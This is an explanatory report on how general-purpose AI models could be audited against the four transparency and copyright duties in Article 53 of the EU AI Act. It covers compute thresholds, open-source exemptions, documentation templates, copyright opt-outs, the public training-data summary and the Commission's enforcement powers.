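# Auditing general-purpose AI models under Article 53 of the EU AI Act

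## General-purpose models, who must comply, and what an audit is

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 53 concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which firms build into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, lists four duties for the companies that supply such models. They must (a) keep technical documentation for the authorities, (b) inform the firms that build on the model, (c) have a policy for complying with copyright law, and (d) publish a summary of the content used for training. An auditor has to establish whether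 the documents are true, but many of their statements concern training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

### How a model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To build one, developers first collect text. They use programs called crawlers to copy web pages in bulk, and add books, computer code, licensed archives and collections that others have compiled. They remove duplicates and material they judge poor, then cut the rest into short pieces called tokens. In pre-training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model can write fluently and has learned many facts. Engineers call this method self-supervision because the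 correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

Next, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass an automatic check. Contractors write some of the training material, some comes from users' conversations, and other models generate much of it. The company then releases the model in one of two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download ("open weights").

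A trained model contains no list of its sources. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, and each parameter is influenced by a vast amount of text. Apart from passages the model has memorised and can reproduce nearly word for word, the only record of its training data is in the company's data stores, code and logs, if the company kept them.

Companies have several reasons to keep that record secret. The choice and cleaning of data helps make one model better than another, so companies treat the mixture as a trade secret. A list of sources would also help rightsholders who want to sue, and it could draw attention to personal data. Contracts with publishers may forbid disclosure too. It is hard to tell which reason matters most to a given company, and outsiders cannot distinguish a legitimate trade secret from a concealed infringement. Article 53 itself requires the authorities to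 treat whatever they obtain as confidential, and duty (b) leaves trade secrets protected.

### Which models count

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before their release. The article gives no numerical threshold, which left companies with small models unsure whether it covered them.

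Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure as typical of models with one billion parameters and a large training set. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²³.

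The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech passes both parts of the test but still falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because transcription is a narrow task. The rules can also cover a model below the compute threshold if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so in practice they determine which models the rules cover.

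The Act sets a higher threshold for models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and can significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about that many. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers in this class have further duties under Article 55, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-purpose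 AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ figure as under review.

Companies calculate this computation themselves. They may track the use of their processors or work from the model's design, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. For the lower threshold, they count the computation that directly adjusted the weights. For the higher one, they must also count other computation that improved the model, such as generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discarded. An auditor who doubts which side of a threshold a model falls on would therefore need the company's own hardware records before looking at any of the four duties.

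### Who the provider is

A provider is the person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. This includes providers based outside the EU, which must normally appoint a representative inside it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot. If a company uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the provider is the company rather than the repository. Under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

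Some developers may prefer to stay out of the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another firm builds the model into a product that it sells there, that firm becomes the model's provider. It must then document a model whose training it may never have observed, so an auditor could find that an honest provider has no documentation to offer.

Many firms also take an existing model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a firm as a provider if its modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. This substitute can be much stricter. For example, if the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a firm that knows the figure becomes a provider above 3 × 10²⁴, while a firm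 that cannot find it out becomes one above about 3.3 × 10²², a threshold about ninety times lower.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold and meant the rule mainly for the future. If a firm's modification does reach it, the firm's duties under Article 53 cover only the modification and the data used for it. The record of the resulting model is then split between two companies, and perhaps neither can vouch for all of it.

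### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from duties (a) and (b), the technical documentation and the information for firms that build on the model. They must still meet duties (c) and (d), the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. The European Commission's reason is that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

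To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence permits only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if the provider charges for it, which includes hosting it only on a site that carries paid advertising. Providers may still sell optional support and keep proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses. Many models that the press calls "open source" have disqualifying licence terms, so an auditor has to read the licence before deciding which duties apply.

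Anyone can examine the weights of a model that does qualify, but its provider doesn't have to keep the confidential file that Article 53 requires from providers of closed models. Its training data can also be just as hidden as a closed model's.

### Dates, amendments and numbering

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers an older model throughout its life, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the large pre-training run and including everything the same provider does to the model afterwards. A version released in 2026 may therefore keep the later deadline if it is built on a pre-training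 run whose first product was on the market before 2 August 2025. An auditor would have to ask which run a version is built on, because product names are a poor guide.

Under the guidelines, providers of these older models also need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where they cannot undo past actions, where information on the training data no longer exists, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the public summary. Auditors in 2027 will encounter these gaps and will have to judge whether the records a provider reports missing really are missing.

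The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Articles 51 to 55 and the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), which takes the amendment into account, still gives August 2027 for the older models. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so the July 2025 Code of Practice, which providers may follow to demonstrate compliance, remains voluntary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained powers to inspect business premises. Those powers cover AI systems under its supervision, such as a company's chatbot built on its own model, but not the company's duties for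 the model itself.

The adopted Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V. The 2021 proposal was divided into titles instead of chapters, and its Article 53, in Title V, dealt with regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new systems (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). Title VI dealt with governance by a European AI board and national authorities. Neither title covered general-purpose models, which the legislators added during the negotiations, so a commentary that cites "Title VI" or an "Article 53" on sandboxes is referring to a draft.

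### What an audit is

In an audit, someone other than the party making a claim checks it against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. For example, a provider might claim that its crawler respects opt-outs, the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining. The auditor first sets a criterion, such as that the crawler copied no page after the site had posted a valid notice. The auditor then gathers evidence, perhaps by comparing the crawler's logs with dated copies of the notices, and states a conclusion and how confident they are in it. If a researcher gets a chatbot to recite a newspaper article, that is evidence, but it becomes an audit finding only when someone identifies the promise or legal duty it contradicts.

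Much depends on who does the checking. In an internal review, employees who did not write the document check it. They know where the records are and can see nearly all of them, but they answer to the management whose compliance is in question, and the public rarely reads the result. A company can also hire an outside firm to do an audit. The firm brings a fresh perspective and has a reputation to protect, but the company usually sets the scope, decides what the firm may see and controls whether the report is published.

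For an audit to be independent, the auditor must come from outside the company and have no stake in the result, and the company must not be able to narrow the questions, withhold inconvenient records or suppress the report. The company can still pay the auditor, as businesses do for the statutory audit of their accounts, but this calls for rules on appointment, dismissal and conflicts of interest. Academics who test a model without the provider's involvement are independent in the most obvious sense, but they have no right to see anything that the public cannot.

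Official inspection relies on legal compulsion. For general-purpose models, the inspector is the Commission, which can demand information and, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, request access to a model for evaluation. It can choose its own questions and does not need the provider's consent. It must also choose which models to examine, and may leave most unexamined.

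Article 53 requires no independent audit. A provider writes the required documents, cooperates with the authorities, and demonstrates compliance through a code of practice or by other adequate means that the Commission assesses. The Act provides for third-party assessment elsewhere, but its definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

### What an auditor can see

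Auditors also have different levels of access, which affects how well they can answer a question. The table shows this for the question of whether a model's training data included articles from a newspaper that had opted out.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it can show about the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | A long word-for-word passage suggests that the article was in the data. Failure to produce one proves little. |
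| White-box | The weights and internal computations as well | The auditor can measure how predictable the model finds each word of an article. This gives better statistics, but still no list of sources. |
| Documents | Technical files, policies, contracts, logs and answers from staff | The auditor learns what the company recorded about its sources, which is only as good as the record. |
| Data | The training collection, or a means of searching it | The auditor can look for the articles directly, but must confirm that this collection trained this model. |

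Each level of access does not necessarily include the one before it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, and an inspector who can see the full data collection may be unable to run the model. Data access also requires records that tie the files to the training run, because a company could show an auditor a clean collection that differs from the one it used. Even with those records, finding a newspaper article in the collection does not settle whether the company broke the rules, because it may have bought a licence or copied the text before the newspaper opted out.

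Anyone with an account can get black-box access to a model on public sale, but documents are harder to get. Under Article 53, the authorities can request the technical documentation, firms that build on the model receive a version for their own use, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The article gives nobody a right to search the training data itself.

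## What Article 53 requires and what would count as compliance

Article 53 mostly requires providers to produce documentation. It sets no standard for how good or safe a model must be, and whether the provider collected its data lawfully depends on other laws, such as copyright and data protection law. An auditor therefore has to turn each duty into claims about a document, such as that it existed on the day of release, covers every item the law lists, and gives figures that match the provider's records. Anyone who has the document can check it against the legal list, but checking the figures requires access to the provider's records.

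The criteria come from several texts. Annexes XI and XII to the Act list the minimum contents of the two sets of documentation, and an official template sets the layout of the public summary. The Code of Practice adds detailed measures for the documentation and the copyright policy. The template is mandatory, unlike the Code, and the European Commission calls it the sole guidance for the summaries.

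### Technical documentation for the authorities

Under duty (a), a provider keeps an up-to-date file on the model and hands it over when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the legal text on the website of a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, divides the contents into two lists. The first applies to every provider with this duty. It starts with a general description: the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, formats of input and output, and licence. It then requires more detail on:

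- the tools, infrastructure and instructions that a firm needs to build the model into a product;
- the design of the model and its training, with the reasons for the main choices and what the model is designed to optimise for;
- the data for training, testing and validation, including its type and provenance, how much there was, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases;
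- the computation and time that training took;
- the model's energy consumption, which the provider may estimate from the computation.

The annex requires all this "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small provider can argue for providing less documentation. An auditor should ask the reason for each omission.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns the annex into a form and specifies how precise each answer must be. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation to at least two significant figures. National authorities get rougher values, such as the computation to the nearest power of ten. The form also recommends lengths for written answers, including 300 words on how the provider obtained and selected its data, 300 on how it cleaned the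 data, and 400 on how it detected unsuitable sources such as illegal content. A training set can draw on millions of websites, so 300 words can describe it only in outline. To test the description, an auditor needs the inventories and code behind it.

An estimate given to two significant figures may also look more accurate than it is. With the 30 per cent error that the European Commission (2025) allows for the computation thresholds, the actual amount behind a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵. Providers are also expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which an auditor can use to recalculate the estimate.

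Energy figures are harder to compare between companies. The Commission can set methods for measuring computation and energy, but where it has not, the form lets each provider describe its own. A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a computing or hardware supplier withholds critical information, and it should then say what kind of information it lacks. If the same form reports how much computation the training took, an auditor has grounds to question the "N/A", because the annex allows providers to estimate energy from computation.

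There is also a gap in the coverage of evaluation results, which show what the model can do and where it fails. Article 53(1)(a) includes them in the file for every model, but Annex XI itemises them only in its second list, which applies to models with systemic risk. The form that Oliver and Bommasani provide follows the first list and has no field for them, so the provider of a smaller model could complete every field and still omit something named in the article. Since the annex sets only a minimum, the safer reading is that the provider must keep its evaluation results in the file too.

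Providers do not routinely send the file to anyone. The Code of Practice's Transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani) limits requests to items that the authorities strictly need for the task at hand, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. A provider could therefore put off writing the file until a request arrives. Signatories of the Code commit to having it ready when they place the model on the market, protecting it from unintended alterations, and keeping earlier versions until ten years after that date. Dated versions would be an auditor's best evidence that the provider did not reconstruct the file later. Where available, the form also includes evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor can use it to confirm that the file describes the model on sale.

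### Information for firms that build on the model

Duty (b) serves downstream providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. Annex XII repeats much of the general description in Annex XI and adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, which software versions it needs, and how much input it can take at once. It requires the type, provenance and curation methods of the data, but not the quantity of data, the checks for bias, or information about computation and energy.

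The Code gives downstream providers less information than a literal reading of Annex XII would. The annex includes the "number of parameters", but the Code's form shows them only which of eight ranges the model falls into, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. For data provenance, they see which boxes the model provider has ticked on a short list that includes web crawling, user data and publicly available datasets. Article 53 protects trade secrets in these disclosures, which may explain the ranges. An auditor who works from the annex alone could still report the missing parameter count as a shortfall.

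The European Commission expects model providers to give downstream providers the basic package without being asked. Under the Code, downstream providers can also request further information they need to understand the model or meet their own legal duties. Signatories must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most unless circumstances are exceptional. An auditor can check whether they do so from a log of requests and replies, and ask a sample of customers whether the log is complete.

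### The copyright policy

Duty (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular with rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for copying done for this purpose, if the person copying has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out.

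The Code's copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has five measures. Under the first, a company sets out its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date, implements it, and makes particular staff responsible for it. An auditor can check the document in an afternoon, but would need interviews, crawler settings and records of decisions to check that staff implement the policy.

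The second measure, on lawful access, requires signatories not to bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers. Their crawlers must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The chapter provides for an EU web page with links to the official lists of these sites. The exclusion depends on a site's status at the time of crawling, so an auditor needs the lists as they stood then.

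The third measure requires signatories' crawlers to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which automated visitors may fetch which pages, and to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a picture. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and the opt-outs they follow, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. The chapter also encourages companies that run a search engine to ensure that opting out of AI training does not hurt a site's place in the search index. Publishers might consider this the most important provision, but because it is only encouraged, an auditor could not record its absence as a breach of the Code.

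The fourth measure requires signatories to use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough instead of a ban in the terms. The fifth measure requires signatories to provide a contact point and a procedure for complaints. They must handle substantiated complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, so a file of complaints with dates and outcomes would be the natural evidence.

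The second and third measures apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. They do not cover downloading a collection that someone else has already crawled, which the chapter leaves to copyright law. A signatory that obtained all its web text this way could follow both measures without reading a robots.txt file. However, Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole, so an auditor could reasonably fault a policy that ignores downloaded collections even if the signatory has followed the Code. The Code's documentation form helps the auditor because it requires the provider to explain how it obtained the rights to third-party data, unless the public summary already does so.

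It is less clear when a copyright infringement also breaches Article 53. The article requires the provider to have a copyright policy, while the courts decide whether a particular copy was lawful. According to the Code's copyright chapter, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Equally, an isolated infringement may not breach Article 53, since a crawler can make a mistake even when the provider's policy is sound. But if the crawler ignores opt-outs month after month, it is hard to argue that the provider has put its policy in place at all.

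### The public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a three-part form for duty (d). The first part identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data as a whole. The second lists the data sources. The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and all kinds of data, copyrighted or not.

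The first part gives data sizes only in broad bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. For images, the cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion images, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Providers may instead state an approximate size in another unit. They must also give the latest date on which they acquired data and describe the languages it covers.

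In the second part, the detail depends on where the data came from.

The provider must name each large public dataset (one that anyone can download free of charge) and link to it if possible. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets used for a given type of content, after cleaning, so there can be at most 33 for each type. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could describe a dataset of 290 billion tokens in general terms without naming it. The provider may not split a dataset to bring the pieces under the limit.

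**Licensed and private datasets.** A provider that licenses data commercially from rightsholders only has to state that such licences exist and which types of content they cover. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know, because they are parties to the contracts. The provider names other private collections if they are publicly known and describes the rest.

**Scraped websites.** The provider must give the names of its crawlers, their purposes and behaviour, the period of collection and the kinds of site they visited. It must also list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them, while a small firm with the same data would list 1,000. Entries take the form "example.com",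 so they don't show which pages the provider copied.

**Other data.** The provider must state whether it trained the model on users' conversations with its AI models or on data from its other services, and describe those services. For synthetic data, meaning material that an AI model generated, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used. It must also describe any remaining sources, such as books it digitised itself.

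The template treats snapshots of Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, as public datasets rather than scraped websites. A provider that trains on one must name the archive if it counts as large, but need not list any of the domains inside it. If the provider collected the same pages with its own crawler, it would have to list the main domains. A newspaper might therefore not find its domain listed by a provider that used the archive, even though its articles were in the training data.

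The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on data that requires a change to the summary, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A summary for a later version may cover only the added data and link to the summary of the original model. An auditor may have to follow several links to find the summary of the original training data, and cannot reach it that way if any link is broken.

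### The duties as audit criteria

The table restates the four duties as tests. The tests are for an auditor who can see the company's records, since outsiders can apply only parts of the table.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Evidence that would prove compliance | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation | The AI Office and, through it, national authorities, on request | A file dated no later than release that covers Annex XI, with training logs, data inventories and hardware records that match it | No file at release, missing items without a good reason, or figures that the records contradict |
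| (b) Information for downstream providers | Firms that build on the model; authorities can also request it | Documents that cover Annex XII, proof that customers received them, prompt answers to questions, and tests that bear out the stated capabilities and limits | A missing item, a known weakness left out, or a customer who cannot meet its own duties for lack of information |
| (c) Copyright policy | The company and, on request, the AI Office; the Code only encourages a public summary | A written policy, named staff, crawler logs that agree with dated opt-outs, purchase and licence records, and a complaints file | No policy, a policy that leaves out opt-outs or a major source of data, or routine practice that departs from it |
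| (d) Public summary | Everyone | A complete template online by the day of release, and a data inventory that yields the same datasets, domains and sizes | No summary, empty required fields, a missing large dataset or top domain, or an overdue update |

Most of the failures in the table are omissions, which outsiders will find hard to detect in a document that looks complete. Anyone can still check the summary's visible form, for example by looking for empty fields, and several groups have done so since the duty began to apply.

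### Vague standards

Some of the wording in Article 53 requires judgement, such as the requirement that the public summary be "sufficiently detailed". Under Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, help rightsholders to enforce their rights, and take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict, because a novelist wants to know whether a company copied a particular book, and the company would call that kind of detail technical or secret. The European Commission settled most of the conflict in its template for the summary, so whether a summary is detailed enough now depends largely on whether the provider has completed each field properly.

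Auditors still need to use judgement when assessing the descriptive fields. The template requires a comprehensive description of the scraped content and lists example types of website, such as news sites, blogs, forums and government portals, so an entry that reads only "publicly available web pages" would be hard to defend. In other fields, providers can omit details that are not relevant or practicable to obtain. An auditor would have to ask why omitted details were impracticable to obtain, particularly if the provider's engineers use them every day.

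The notice recommends that providers disclose, when the owner of a website outside the top 10 per cent asks, whether they scraped and used protected content from a given domain. This is voluntary, so a refusal does not breach the duty. The template is a minimum, and companies may publish more.

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give downstream providers both the items listed in Annex XII and information that enables a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Downstream providers need that understanding to integrate the model into their products and to fulfil their legal obligations (Recital 101). Annex XII has no separate item for capabilities, limitations or test results, so a model provider can supply every listed item and still fail to comply.

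An auditor can test the documentation against a customer's product. Suppose a firm builds a program that ranks job applicants and needs to know how reliably the model reads CVs in Polish. If the provider has measured this and found poor results, but has given the firm only the model's size, licence and file formats, the firm does not have a good understanding of the model. If the provider has never measured it, the case is less clear, because the article does not expressly require new tests for each customer. The auditor would at least expect the provider to document that it had not tested the model in Polish.

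The third vague phrase is "state-of-the-art technologies", which providers must use to identify opt-outs. Signatories of the Code must follow robots.txt. The Code also covers protocols that international or European standards bodies have adopted, and others that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation to identify which protocols are generally agreed. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes the aim as a list of feasible and broadly accepted protocols for companies to respect when they crawl the web. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026) says the consultation closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned. In July, the Commission told the European Parliament (2026) that it was still working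 with stakeholders to reach agreement.

Without an agreed list, an auditor can hold a signatory to robots.txt with some confidence, but will have to argue for most other protocols case by case. Even with a list, a valid opt-out could use a method that is not on it, because the copyright directive lets rightsholders reserve their works in any appropriate manner and the Code leaves that right intact. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission also plans to review the list at least every two years. An auditor should therefore judge a crawl by the technology available when it took place, and will need the dates in the crawler's logs as much as their contents to do so.

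### The Code, a harmonised standard or other means

Article 53(4) gives providers three ways to demonstrate compliance. They can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, comply with such a standard, or show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". Only compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties the standard covers. The article does not attach this presumption to the Code of Practice, although commentaries often say it does.

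A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must disprove conformity, and calls the benefit "unique to harmonised standards". Signatories of the Code do not get this protection. They have a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Commission can still find the argument insufficient.

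No provider can yet use the presumption of conformity for its Article 53 duties, because the standards in preparation deal with high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records a July 2026 standard on quality management. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first.

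In the meantime, signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to it, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. Even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, in the words of Oliver and Bommasani. An auditor should therefore treat a signature as showing which criteria the company has chosen, and then check whether the company meets them.

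A company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. They may depart from the Code, for example by respecting opt-outs through a central register instead of reading each website's file, if they can show that their method meets the legal duty. An auditor would request the gap analysis first, since it shows where the company believes it can justify a difference.

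Article 53(4) requires alternative means of compliance from providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. This only makes sense if it refers to providers who do neither, because the same paragraph allows providers to rely on a code until a standard appears. Read literally, the "or" would also include every signatory to a code, since there is no standard yet to comply with.

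The word "approved" also no longer fits well, because the Commission can no longer give a code general validity. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, takes the utmost account of the European AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment of the codes' adequacy. Providers can use a favourably assessed code to demonstrate compliance, but the assessment still does not create a presumption of compliance.

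### Safety duties outside Article 53

An audit of Article 53 would not establish whether a model is safe, because the main safety duties are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the provision, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The two sets of duties overlap in the technical documentation, where the second list in Annex XI requires a detailed account of the evaluations and any adversarial testing. A provider could describe a dangerous model accurately and satisfy Article 53 while breaching Article 55. It could also run excellent safety tests but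 breach Article 53 by publishing a false summary of the model. Article 54 separately covers the duty to appoint an EU representative, from which the European Commission exempts qualifying open-source models without systemic risk.

### What the AI Office will leave unchecked

The European Commission's notice says that the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template for its training data summary correctly, and may require corrections. Under recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office will not assess training data work by work or check whether specific content was used. If a photographer complains that a model was trained on her pictures, the AI Office can check the provider's summary against the template, but it will not search the data for her pictures. The notice refers rightsholders to mediation and to remedies under national and EU law, including the right to seek information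 under the EU's intellectual property enforcement directive.

How much this leaves unchecked depends on the meaning of "correctly". If it covers only the form of the entries, a company could invent a plausible list of domains and pass. If it also covers their truth, the AI Office would have to compare them with the company's records. The notice supports the second reading, since it calls for accurate information given in good faith and confirms that the AI Office has all its enforcement powers under the Act for this duty. The ban on work-by-work assessment does not prevent such a comparison. An inspector can recalculate the top 10 per cent of domains from a table of domain names and data volumes, and apply the 3 per cent rule to a list of dataset sizes, without examining individual works.

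Even a thorough check of that kind would not show whether a certain book was in an unnamed private collection, whether the company had a valid licence for it, or whether a crawler copied a particular page after its owner had opted out. The remaining 90 per cent of scraped domains, or nearly all domains scraped by a small firm, have no public entry to verify. A rightsholder who wants an answer about one work must persuade the company to give it, obtain it through a court, or look for traces of the work in the model's output.

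## The Commission's powers and the first requests for information

Under Article 88 of the Act, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it does so through the AI Office. National authorities, which supervise most AI systems, can ask the Commission to act. The AI Office can start with informal talks, demand documents, examine the model, order a provider to correct a failing and, through the Commission, impose a fine. Apart from a lawsuit, these powers are the main way to get evidence of whether a provider meets its Article 53 duties.

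### From talks to a fine

The AI Office usually begins with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff ask a provider how it meets its duties and discuss improvements. The European Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Commission can fine a provider under the Act for misleading information only if the provider gave it in reply to a formal request, so being evasive in these talks is less risky. Under the Act, the AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" before it sends a formal request, seeks access to a model or orders a measure.

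Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. An auditor would care most about the additional information, since it could include crawler logs, data inventories and licences. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

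If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 92 requires a request for access to the model to state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. In an Article 53 case, the AI Office would therefore have to ask for information first and be able to explain why the answers were insufficient.

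Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures where they are necessary and appropriate. It can require a provider to comply with Article 53, for example by publishing a missing summary. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

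A provider that offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk may avoid such an order. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law, where a company changes its conduct without a formal finding that it broke the rules. The Act provides for this only where the commitments address systemic risks, so a provider with an incomplete training data summary has no similar option, though it can complete the summary.

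Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum is the maximum for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than 9 billion euros. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaches Article 53, ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access to its model or disobeys a corrective measure. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

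### What the implementing rules add

The Act left the practical details of evaluations and fines to later rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, supplies them. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

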